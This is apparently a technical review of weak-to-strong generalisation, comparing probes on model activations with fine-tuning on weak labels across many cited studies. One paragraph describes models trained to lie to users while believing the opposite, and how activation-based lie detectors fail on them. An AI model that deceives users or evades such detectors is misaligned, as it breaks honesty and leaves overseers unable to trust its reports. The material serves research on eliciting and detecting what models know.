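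Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | What an ordinary ground-truth probe shows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | Measured directly |
| Coherence | Rephrased statements get the same verdict, and negated ones the opposite | Nothing, unless the test set includes such variants |
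| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | Nothing, if each dataset gets its own probe |
| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output | Nothing without further tests |

The evidence that models represent truth uniformly is mixed at best. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's result that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differs between positive and negative phrasings. A model may therefore track truth differently in different cases, with no single representation that counts as belief.

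Representing what is true may help a language model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann make this argument in reply to critics who reject the whole project because a language model only predicts the next token. They say this objection confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. Whether language models also represent what is true is an empirical question.

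A weak-to-strong study does not need all four criteria. Researchers can test whether fine-tuning can bring out an answer without showing coherence and uniformity across subjects, but they need to show both to make a claim about what the model "believes".

### Probes that beat the model's own answers

The strongest support for step 4 comes from experiments in which a probe outperforms everything observable in the model's outputs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact relative to a way of scoring answers. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of all pairs of a correct and a plausible incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internals yields a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

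The researchers tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was not among them. A linear probe, trained on about 2,000 other questions, computed the internal score from the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. The output-based scores were the model's probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

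One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The two correct and four incorrect answers formed eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" probability ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and subject. Its average relative lead over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples contained the correct answer. The practical gain was smaller, as choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

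Villuri and colleagues argue that much of the knowledge that seems hidden in a model is already visible in its output probabilities. In their experiment with logical conclusions, the 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to all 1,200 items, half of them false, and so scored 50%. Yet its margin between "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. The margin was generally higher for true conclusions than for false ones, but it was positive for all of them, which is why the model always answered "yes". Moving the cutoff, which requires no access to the model's internals, raised accuracy to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt did about the same. With eight billion parameters, the probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by less than 0.01.

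Comparing the probe with the margin separates cases that a probe alone can't distinguish. If both are high but the answers are poor, the model needs a new cutoff. If only the probe is high, the information fails to reach the output. If both are low, there is no linearly usable information. Villuri and colleagues tested the method on a task about following moves on a grid. With long paths, the margin and probe were both close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.58. With short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the activations contained information that the output lacked.

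K depends only on how the answers to one question rank against each other, so a badly placed cutoff cannot explain the gap in Gekhman and colleagues' results. Differences in the answer text might explain some of it, because Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write free answers, ten features of the visible text can match or beat probes on hidden states. Ranking answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do, removes some shortcuts, such as recognising easy questions, but a correct answer might still differ from the wrong ones in length or style. Until someone runs the text-only baseline on Gekhman and colleagues' data, the 40% gap is good but incomplete evidence of hidden knowledge.

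*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason in writing before they reply. It compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished piece of reasoning: applying a probe to the activations, interrupting the model and making it answer at once, and having a different language model read the text so far. The main models studied were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion.

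On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that relies largely on recall, the probe and the interruption both predicted the answer well from the start, long before it could be predicted from the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times, while the probe was over 90% confident in the eventual answer from the first step. Stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the test and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together as the reasoning progressed.

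The probes learned to predict the model's own final answer, right or wrong. Their success is therefore little evidence that the model knows the correct answer, even though the paper describes the results in terms of "beliefs". The successful probes used attention to combine activations from many tokens, whereas a linear probe on a single token's activations stayed near chance. Forcing the model to answer early also worked, so much of the information was available from its outputs without a probe.

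Models that have learned to hide what they believe are a harder test. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 such models, after checking in their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they told users. Detectors based on activations worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still worked well, partly because the study had chosen models whose beliefs were clear from that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

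### What a high or a low score supports

If the probe clearly beats its control task and a weak baseline, a high score is good evidence for the limited claim that some linear function of the activations predicts the answers to questions of that kind. A student that reaches the same accuracy on those questions after fine-tuning on weak labels may not have learned anything new about the task, since training may only have linked existing information to the output. The probe's score doesn't show whether the pretrained model was already using that information, which has to be tested with an intervention or a comparison with the output margin.

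A low score is harder to interpret. The probe may have had too few labels, or read a layer or token where the answer wasn't available. In the experiment by Boppana and colleagues, for example, single-token probes failed on reasoning from which attention probes could recover the answer. The model may also not have worked out the answer yet. On GPQA-Diamond, a probe at the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would suggest that the model knew almost nothing, but it went on to solve many of the questions.

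Probe accuracy doesn't limit what training can elicit, because fine-tuning can change the computation that produces the activations and so make more of the information linearly usable. This may explain some of fine-tuning's ten-point lead over the ground-truth probe in the 2023 results.

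## When the probe does better than weak-label fine-tuning

Suppose a probe trained on ground-truth labels scores 85% using a strong model's activations before fine-tuning, but the model itself scores only 75% after fine-tuning on weak labels. These numbers are invented because the 2023 text gives none for the fine-tuned model. If the probe passes the usual checks, the activations already carried information about the answer before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have kept those activations and learned the same linear rule, but it produced a less accurate model. The best-supported explanation is that the model can predict some of the errors in the weak labels, so it learns to get the same questions wrong as it fits those labels.

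### Random errors and predictable errors

If 30% of the weak labels in a yes/no task are wrong, how much the errors hurt the student depends on which examples are mislabeled.

Suppose first that the errors are random: whatever the question, its label has a 30% chance of being wrong. A question whose true answer is yes then carries the label "yes" with probability 0.7. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, charges the student −log₂ p for each example, where p is the probability it gave to the label. If the student gives "yes" a probability of q on such questions, its average loss is

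−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7 / q = 0.3 / (1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = 0.7. For questions whose true answer is no, the best q is 0.3. Counting any q above 0.5 as a "yes" then gives the right answer every time, even though the student's answers match only 70% of its training labels.

This requires enough data for the student to average over many questions that it treats alike. A majority vote over labels with this error rate is right 78% of the time with 3 labels, 92% with 11, and 98% with 25.

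Suppose that the supervisor gets every question with a negation wrong and every other question right, and that 30% of the questions contain a negation. A student that can detect negations can predict each of the supervisor's labels with certainty. Copying the supervisor brings the student's loss down to zero, whereas giving the true answers with 70% confidence gives a loss of 0.88 bits per question. The best fit therefore reproduces the supervisor's errors, and more data brings the student closer to that fit. The student's accuracy stays at 70%, the same as the supervisor's, so the PGR is zero.

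Most real supervisors fall somewhere between these extremes. Let e be the share of wrong labels among the questions that the student can't tell apart from a given one. With unlimited data, the best-fitting student answers that question correctly if e is below one half and incorrectly if it is above. The same overall error rate can then lead to very different results:

| Where the 30% of wrong labels fall | Accuracy of the best-fitting student |
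|---|---|
| 30% of the labels in every group of questions | 100% |
| Every label in 30% of the questions, none elsewhere | 70% |
| 60% of the labels in half of the questions, none elsewhere | 50% |

In the last row, the student does worse than its supervisor because it learns to be always wrong where the supervisor is only usually wrong. The value of e also depends on the student. A student that couldn't detect negations couldn't predict the supervisor's errors in the example above, and would average over them as if they were random. Richer representations can therefore make a student better both at the task and at copying the supervisor's mistakes.

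### Testing the effect of error structure

Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on SciQ, a set of science questions, using activations from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. Supervisors and students were both linear classifiers on these activations, but a supervisor used only the first k entries of the vector and the student used more, so the student could match any supervisor exactly by giving the extra entries a weight of zero. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000.

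Burns and colleagues found that these students barely improved on their supervisors. The students agreed with the weak labels much more often than the labels were correct, so they must have learned many of the errors. The researchers then replaced the weak labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels were.

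A third test combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that saw 300 entries. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the predictable ones, as the derivation predicts.

The students in these tests were probes on frozen activations, so keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent a student from imitating its supervisor. A probe trained on ground-truth labels avoids the supervisor's errors because its training data doesn't contain them.

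Burns and colleagues also made the weak labels trivial for fine-tuned language models to imitate. They ended every prompt with "I think this is correct. What do you think?", replacing "correct" with "incorrect" when the weak label called for it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The students had the same pretraining and labels as before, so a lack of knowledge about science or ethics can't explain the drop. The test is extreme, because a supervisor's opinion doesn't normally appear in the question. But a model pretrained on large amounts of human text might predict human judgements nearly as easily as it can copy a stated opinion, and Burns and colleagues list this among the main reasons their results could be too optimistic.

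### How the student picks up errors during training

Agreement between student and supervisor gives a rough measure of imitation. If the supervisor is right on a share s of the test questions and the student agrees with it on a share A, the student must have copied at least (A − s) / (1 − s) of the supervisor's errors, because agreement on the correctly labelled questions contributes at most s to A. For example, if the supervisor is 70% accurate and agreement is 85%, the student has copied at least half of the errors. In the 2023 experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three task families.

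Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. In terms of the derivation, a much smaller model's errors may be closer to random for a large student.

The student also takes time to learn to imitate the supervisor. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of one epoch (a single pass through the training data). Memorising particular examples, as in ordinary overfitting, usually takes several passes, so a student that has seen each example only once is more likely to have learned a general rule about what the supervisor gets wrong.

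How quickly students learn to copy errors in the weak labels depends on the kind of error. When Burns and colleagues put all the errors on the longest questions, the students learned them much faster than the errors of a real weak model. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

Stopping training at the best point according to ground truth raised the PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling, a smaller gain than on the language tasks. A student can therefore perform better during training than at the end. Comparing the probe with only the final student would show a larger lead for the probe than comparing it with the same student at its best.

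The synthetic experiments in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* showed the same pattern. During 2,000 training steps, a well-pretrained student quickly outperformed its supervisor, but its error then slowly rose back towards the supervisor's level. A poorly pretrained student, whose initial alignment with the correct solution was only 0.1, never outperformed its supervisor. On this account, pretraining gives the student a good starting point, and long training on weak labels gradually moves it away from there.

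### Recovering accuracy with the same labels

If imitation is holding the student back, then a training method that discourages it should raise accuracy without any better labels. The confidence loss does this by mixing the weak label with the student's own prediction:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded student prediction

The rounded prediction is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.2. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student still answers "yes", with only slightly less confidence.

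For the largest students, Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.75 over the first 20% of training, passing 0.5 after about 13% of training. From then on, the target for any single example stays on the side the student already favours. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early, before the student has had much time to learn the supervisor's errors.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, and most of that drop came from questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the ground truth more often than the weak labels it had trained on. The confidence loss also reduced overfitting. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training according to ground truth instead of weak labels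 added about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 without the confidence loss.

Both conditions used the same model and weak labels, so the low score under ordinary fine-tuning understated what the model could do. This is better evidence of unused knowledge than a probe's lead, because nobody gave the student more accurate labels. The method did give the student one other piece of information, by setting the cutoff for rounding so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which fits datasets balanced between yes and no. Burns and colleagues report that this cutoff usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings.

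The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, which fits EleutherAI's weak results with it. When the weak label was in the prompt, the average PGR was 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, so the method may have recovered nothing on average.

In preliminary tests, accuracy did not improve with other methods meant to limit how closely the student imitates the weak labels: stronger weight decay, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), LoRA and adding random noise to the weak labels. The noise did make students worse at reproducing the weak labels, especially early in training. Reducing imitation is therefore not enough by itself. Training must also move the student towards the right answers, which the confidence loss does by using the student's own predictions.

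### Correct answers inside models that give wrong ones

A student that has learned to give a wrong answer may still compute the right one in an intermediate step. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Reason to Rote*, using small transformers that they trained from scratch. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a wrong sum. For instance, 3012 + 2473 might be labelled 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong sum differed from the correct one, so the model could fit these examples only by memorising them.

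The model first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled training sums, although it had never seen those answers in training. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong labels, and it eventually reproduced them almost perfectly while still adding new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then applied the model's own unembedding to its middle layers, a method called the logit lens. At layer 2, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At layer 3, it gave the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%. On a second task, with questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a linear probe at layer 5 found the correct name for over 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by chance.

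The models also seemed to need the correct computation to produce the wrong answer. When the researchers removed information about the intermediate person (Adam's mentor) from the activations, the models became worse at recalling the memorised label, even though they could in principle have stored it without working out who the mentor was.

These results show that a network can still contain the right answer when its output is wrong. They also suggest that a probe on the last layer could miss the right answer, because the memorised answer already determined the output by then. But the errors were random and rare, so the correct rule remained by far the best explanation of the data. Training on a weak supervisor that is predictably wrong on 30% of questions is much more likely to change the rule itself, so we can't assume that the correct answer would survive equally well.

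Image classifiers provide a closer parallel to predictable errors. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. The network relied heavily on the background, and in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background it was right only 73.8% of the time. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst accuracy for either kind of bird was 93.7%. The same change raised the worst accuracy from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any mismatched pictures.

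The study also used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The correct label depended on the bottom half, but in one version the digit matched the label in every training image. The network trained on that version relied only on the digit and got 0% right in the worst group of mismatched test images. A logistic regression on its features could still distinguish coats from dresses with high accuracy. The regression didn't reach high accuracy on the hardest pairing, cars and trucks, so the features don't always retain enough information about the bottom image.

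Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a practical method by keeping the biased network and retraining only its last layer on a small set of images in which background and label are uncorrelated. Burns and colleagues cite the work as closely related to their probe after fine-tuning, which also adds a new linear layer to a network that has had biased training. Neither experiment measures the model before its biased training.

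The bird labels were all correct, but the background predicted them nearly as well as the bird did, so the training data barely distinguished the two rules. Weak labels are worse in this respect because some are false, and the false ones fit the supervisor's rule rather than the correct one. The new last layer worked because it was trained on balanced data that distinguished the bird rule from the background rule, an advantage the original network didn't have. The ground-truth probe in a weak-to-strong experiment has the same kind of advantage.

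### When fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also do worse than a probe when every label is correct. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared the two methods on ten image datasets. On test images similar to the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and probing 83%. On images of a different kind, such as sketches instead of photographs, fine-tuning averaged 59% and probing 66%.

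A model with two inputs shows how this happens. Let its output be v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ is a single pretrained feature and v is the last layer. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced b₁ = b₂ = 1, so setting v = 2 makes the output correct for every input. In all the training examples, x₂ is zero.

A probe keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed, finds v = 2 and is right on every input. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. It never changes b₂, because b₂ has no effect on the training error when x₂ is zero. If v starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, v ends at about 1.25 and b₁ at about 1.60. The model is then right on the training examples, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 1.25 instead of 2, because training has adapted only part of the feature to the new last layer.

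Stopping early wouldn't help here, because v rises from 0 to 1.25, well short of 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer linear networks. In their experiments, fine-tuning never matched the probe on unfamiliar images at any point in training, provided that the pretrained features were good and the new images were different enough. They propose fitting a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model from there. In the example, the model would start with v = 2, leaving nothing for fine-tuning to correct. Across the ten datasets, this method did 10 points better than ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar images and 1 point better on familiar ones.

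Burns and colleagues tried the same remedy on weak labels and got no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. This result has three plausible explanations. Their test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, and fine-tuning normally does well in that setting. They also started the last layer from existing unembedding weights instead of random numbers, and according to the theory, a random start causes much of the distortion. A probe fitted to weak labels also reproduces some of the supervisor's errors, so it is a worse starting point than one fitted to correct labels.

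The result was preliminary, and Burns and colleagues say that better tuning might change it, but distortion is unlikely to be the main problem on the 2023 language tasks. If training on weak labels had seriously damaged the features, a probe trained on ground-truth labels should have done worse afterwards, but on average it did better. Distortion is a more plausible explanation when the test questions differ from the training questions, for example because the supervisor could label only one subject.

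### Wrong labels or missing hard examples?

A weak supervisor tends to mislabel hard questions, so a student trained on its labels gets few correctly labeled hard questions, while a probe trained on ground-truth labels gets many. The probe could do better partly because it learns what hard questions look like, and not just because fewer of its labels are wrong.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how much the hard examples matter. They trained models on easy questions with correct labels and tested them on hard ones, using measures of difficulty such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their score resembles the PGR, but its floor is the strong model without any training examples:

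supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

Each term is the accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or nothing. For Llama 2 70B, easy examples in the prompt usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. On science questions, easy and hard examples in the prompt worked equally well. Linear probes and QLoRA (LoRA applied to a compressed model), each trained on only 160 questions, led to similar conclusions.

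Leaving out hard questions therefore does much less harm than one might expect, and it doesn't seem to favour the probe. Hase and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels, using high-school and college questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They trained linear probes on either easy or hard questions, with an error rate twice as high for the hard ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, probes trained on easy questions did better on hard test questions than probes trained on hard ones, so the extra errors outweighed the benefit of training on hard examples.

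A very large difference in difficulty does reduce the share of the gap recovered. On college science questions, prompting recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples but 57% with third-grade examples. When Burns and colleagues trained language models on equal numbers of correctly labelled questions, accuracy also generally rose as they allowed harder ones, although large models often did well with easy questions alone. They defined a hard question as one that only larger models could answer consistently, which may differ from what people find hard.

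Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data. If so, the models might have been recalling hard answers instead of generalising from easy ones. Even then, a few easy examples were enough to draw out the answers, which is what matters for elicitation. Together, the two studies suggest that a ground-truth probe's advantage comes more from correct labels than from hard examples, at least on question-answering tasks like these.

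### Students that do worse than the untouched model

The most direct sign that training has suppressed an ability is a student that does worse than it did before training. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) checked for this by comparing their students with the original strong model, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. They criticise the founding study for mainly comparing students with their supervisors, and argue that a student should also outperform the same model before weak-label training. Some of the 2023 chess students did not meet that standard.

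In one experiment, small open models taught the strong models to answer like a pirate. The small models got the style right but made factual mistakes. One said, in pirate style, that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when the actor was Paul Newman. After fine-tuning on such answers, the strong models picked up the style, but the content of their answers scored substantially lower than before. Worse teachers led to a bigger drop. On two sets of maths problems, fine-tuning did not improve GPT-3.5 Turbo with any of three teachers, and it often made the model much worse.

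Somerstep and colleagues explain this with a linear regression model in which training balances the weak labels against a pull, of strength η, towards the original strong model. If the supervisor makes systematic errors, the student's expected error is at least

(1 / (1 + η))² × (supervisor's bias)² + (η / (1 + η))² × (original model's bias)²

plus a term that is never negative. With η = 0, the student inherits the supervisor's full bias. With η = 1, a quarter of each squared bias remains, and with a very large η the student hardly moves from its original behaviour. If both biases are above zero, no choice of η removes the error. Purely random errors are different: with η = 0 they leave the student unbiased, though it needs more data than it would with correct labels.

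Their own method doesn't train on the weak answers directly. It shows the strong model a few of them as examples in a prompt, has it write new answers to the other training questions, and then fine-tunes it on those. The strong model can pick up the style from the examples and supply the facts itself. With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as the teacher, GPT-4o mini received these scores out of 10 on a short version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

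| Training method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak answers mixed with the strong model's own | 7.92 | 2.38 |
| Answers rewritten by the strong model | 7.33 | 7.99 |

The method in the second row stands in for the confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't run because they had no access to the models' weights. It protected the content but lost most of the style, as a large η would.

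This study had no probe, but the strong model's performance before fine-tuning on the weak labels serves a similar purpose. It indicates what the model could already do, without requiring correct labels. Two differences from the founding study limit the comparison. The strong models were finished chatbots that already gave good answers by default, so their knowledge wasn't latent. Also, GPT-4o scored the answers, so it's unclear how much the pirate accent alone lowered the content scores.

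### Did the probe only have better labels?

A ground-truth probe's lead over a fine-tuned student probably doesn't show that fine-tuning is the worse method, because the probe trained on correct answers and the student trained on weak labels. The weak-label probes on SciQ copied their supervisors' errors, and EleutherAI's weak-label probes mostly did worse than fine-tuned students. There is little evidence that a probe would keep its lead if trained on the same weak labels, except perhaps on unfamiliar kinds of test questions.

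The objection is weaker when the question is what the model contained. Fitting a probe doesn't change the activations, so correct labels can only help find information that is already in them. How much the labels helped depends on how many there were. If a probe is nearly as accurate with 50 correct labels as with 10,000, the labels were mainly needed to indicate which task the researchers wanted. If accuracy keeps rising up to 10,000 labels, the probe may have learned much of the task from them, and its score is weaker evidence of what weak labels could have brought out.

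A ground-truth probe that beats the student is evidence that the activations held usable information about the task that the student's answers did not reflect. It doesn't show that weak labels alone could have recovered that information. The confidence loss and the rewritten answers are better evidence for that claim, because both raised performance without any ground-truth labels, although neither works in every setting.

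Two easy additions would make the pattern much easier to interpret. The first is a probe trained on the same weak labels as the student. If this probe also beats the student, changing the weights did some harm, whether through distortion or closer imitation. If it does no better than the student, the ground-truth probe's lead most likely comes from its labels. The second addition is the score of the original model, before any fine-tuning, with a plain prompt. A student that scores lower than this has lost an ability the model could already show, and the difference in labels between the probe and the student can't explain that loss.

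## When fine-tuning does better than the probe

With ground-truth labels for both methods, fine-tuning averaged 82% on the 2023 language tasks and the linear probe 72%. Wrong labels can't explain this gap, because neither method had any. There are at least four other explanations:

- The final activations encode the answer in a form that a linear classifier can't read.
- The answer is easier to read at another layer or token.
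- The probe had too few labels to find the right direction.
- Fine-tuning taught the model something it didn't know.

If fine-tuning taught the model something new, the fine-tuned model's score overstates what the model knew beforehand. Under any of the other explanations, the model already knew more than the probe's score shows.

The layer and token that the probe reads matter because fine-tuning can use the whole network. It can strengthen a feature that was clear in a middle layer but weak by the last one, or change the attention so that information from an earlier token reaches the final token.

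The number of labels could matter even if both methods used the same ones. A probe starts with no information about which of thousands of directions is relevant. Fine-tuning may have had an advantage because its last layer started from the model's old unembedding weights. If the probe's accuracy is still rising when all the labels have been used, its score is weak evidence about the best accuracy a linear readout could reach.

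### Two readable bits and an unreadable combination

Activations can determine an answer completely without a linear probe finding it. For example, suppose a model's final activation has two entries, a and b. The entry a is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. The entry b is 1 if the sentence negates the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The sentence is true when exactly one of the two entries is 1, which is the exclusive-or of a and b. The four combinations of a and b are equally common.

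A linear probe can read either entry perfectly, using the score a − 0.5 or b − 0.5. To judge the whole sentence, it needs weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c that work in all four cases:

| a | b | Is the sentence true? | Linear score | Non-linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | c | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + c | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + c | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + c | 0 |

The linear scores of the two true sentences add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do those of the two false sentences. The true sentences therefore can't both score above zero while the false ones both score below it. A straight boundary can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by answering "yes" whenever at least one entry is 1.

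Logistic regression doesn't even find that boundary, because its average loss is lowest when w₁, w₂ and c are all zero. The probe then gives every sentence a 50% chance of being true. Any weights that raise the score of one true sentence make another case worse, and a confident mistake adds more to the loss than an equally confident correct answer removes. The ROC AUC is 0.5 whatever the weights. The score differences between each true sentence and each false one are w₁, w₂, −w₁ and −w₂, so the true sentence scores higher exactly as often as it scores lower.

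Two non-linear units are enough to solve the problem. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table is

ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

and a cutoff of 0.5 classifies every sentence correctly. The activations thus contain one full bit of usable information for this small network and none for a linear classifier.

Fine-tuning could reach the same result by changing an earlier layer so that it writes the product ab into a third entry. The answer would then be a + b − 2ab, which is linear in the new activations. Whether the model "knew" the answer before depends partly on how we define knowing. It had never combined a and b, but it already represented both, so it had very little left to learn.

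A non-linear probe would succeed here too, even though the original model never computed whether the sentence was true. Its success would show that the information needed for the answer was present, but the probe would have done the last step of the reasoning itself. Larger non-linear probes can do much more of the reasoning, which is why they need the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced.

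### EleutherAI's probes on Llama 3

Fine-tuning also tends to do better than probes when the labels are weak. In EleutherAI's experiments with Qwen1.5 and Llama 3, the linear and nearest-neighbour probes did worse than the fine-tuned student on many datasets and occasionally did better.

The team hoped stronger regularisation would help the probes. It thought the weak labels favour the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb, while the strong model is initially biased towards the correct rule. Stronger regularisation should make a probe rely more on whatever is prominent in the activations and less on the details of the labels. For the nearest-neighbour probe, this means using more neighbours, but on most datasets its performance fell steadily as the number rose above 50. On the datasets where logistic regression worked at all, it did best with a penalty of about 0.01.

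Probes on middle layers did slightly better than those on early or late ones, so the founding study may have lost some accuracy by probing the last layer. But a difference this small wouldn't account for ten points.

The nearest-neighbour result is weaker evidence against non-linear encoding than it might seem. A nearest-neighbour probe would easily solve the two-bit example, since a sentence's nearest neighbours would share both of its bits. But when vectors have thousands of entries, the nearest neighbours may be questions on the same topic or of similar length, and the two relevant bits would have little effect on which neighbours the probe uses.

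EleutherAI also used the probes to clean the training data. In one experiment, it dropped the 10% of examples where a probe disagreed most with the weak label. In another, it trained the student on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's. Separately, it had the fine-tuned student relabel the data for a fresh copy of Llama, and repeated this once. None of these methods consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training.

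Because these methods failed, the team suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about the tasks. This is reasonable for this pair of models, but the evidence is indirect, since the failure of several methods doesn't show that a better one is impossible. The model trained on ground truth also beat the student in many cases. If the team is right, the remaining gap must have come from something other than prior knowledge, such as new learning.

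The team's own results also contain an apparent exception. On a few datasets, a probe beat the student even though both were trained on the same weak labels and the probe used only what was already in the activations. Unless these differences were noise, the student did not use some of that information.

EleutherAI doesn't report a ground-truth probe, which would have helped test the suggestion that the student had brought out everything the model knows. A probe that clearly beat the student would have disproved this, but a worse one would not have proved it, because a linear probe can miss some of what the model knows. The team also warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models, where the founding study found a much bigger benefit from the confidence loss.

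### Theories with fixed features

Mathematical models of weak-to-strong training can show which explanations are possible. Each one must include an assumption about what the strong model has already learned before this training starts, and that assumption largely determines whether the strong model's gain counts as elicitation.

The simplest theories keep the features fixed and train only a linear readout, as a probe does. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies two linear classifiers that use different features of the same examples. The weak one trains on a small set of correct labels, then labels a larger set for the strong one to train on. Both have more features than training labels, so they can fit those labels exactly, and both use the smallest weights that do so.

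The crucial assumption is that the strong model's features vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, and that one of those few determines the correct answer. The weak model's features emphasise this direction less. The strong model's features don't show which of the prominent directions is the right one, but there are far fewer of these directions to choose from than there are features.

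Wu and Sahai prove that the student can then approach perfect accuracy even when its labels are barely better than coin flips. Its accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ) / π

where λ is the strength of the correct signal in the learned classifier divided by the strength of everything else. If the two are equal, λ is 1 and the accuracy is 75%. If the signal is ten times stronger, accuracy is about 97%. The student could have copied the supervisor exactly, so inability to represent the errors isn't what protects it. The errors lie mostly in directions that its features play down, while the small correct part of the supervisor's rule lies in a direction they emphasise.

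The theory also shows that a probe trained on too few labels can give a misleading result. In some cases, the strong classifier is near chance when trained on the supervisor's small set of correct labels, but nearly perfect when trained on the much larger set of weak labels. A researcher who tried only the small set would wrongly conclude that the features contained nothing useful.

Wu and Sahai expect their results to apply to linear probes on a large model's activations if there are enough features relative to labels. Once weak labels far outnumber features, they expect the probe to imitate the weak model. A probe that uses 4,096 activations as features and is trained on tens of thousands of weak labels would be outside the range where the theory predicts a gain.

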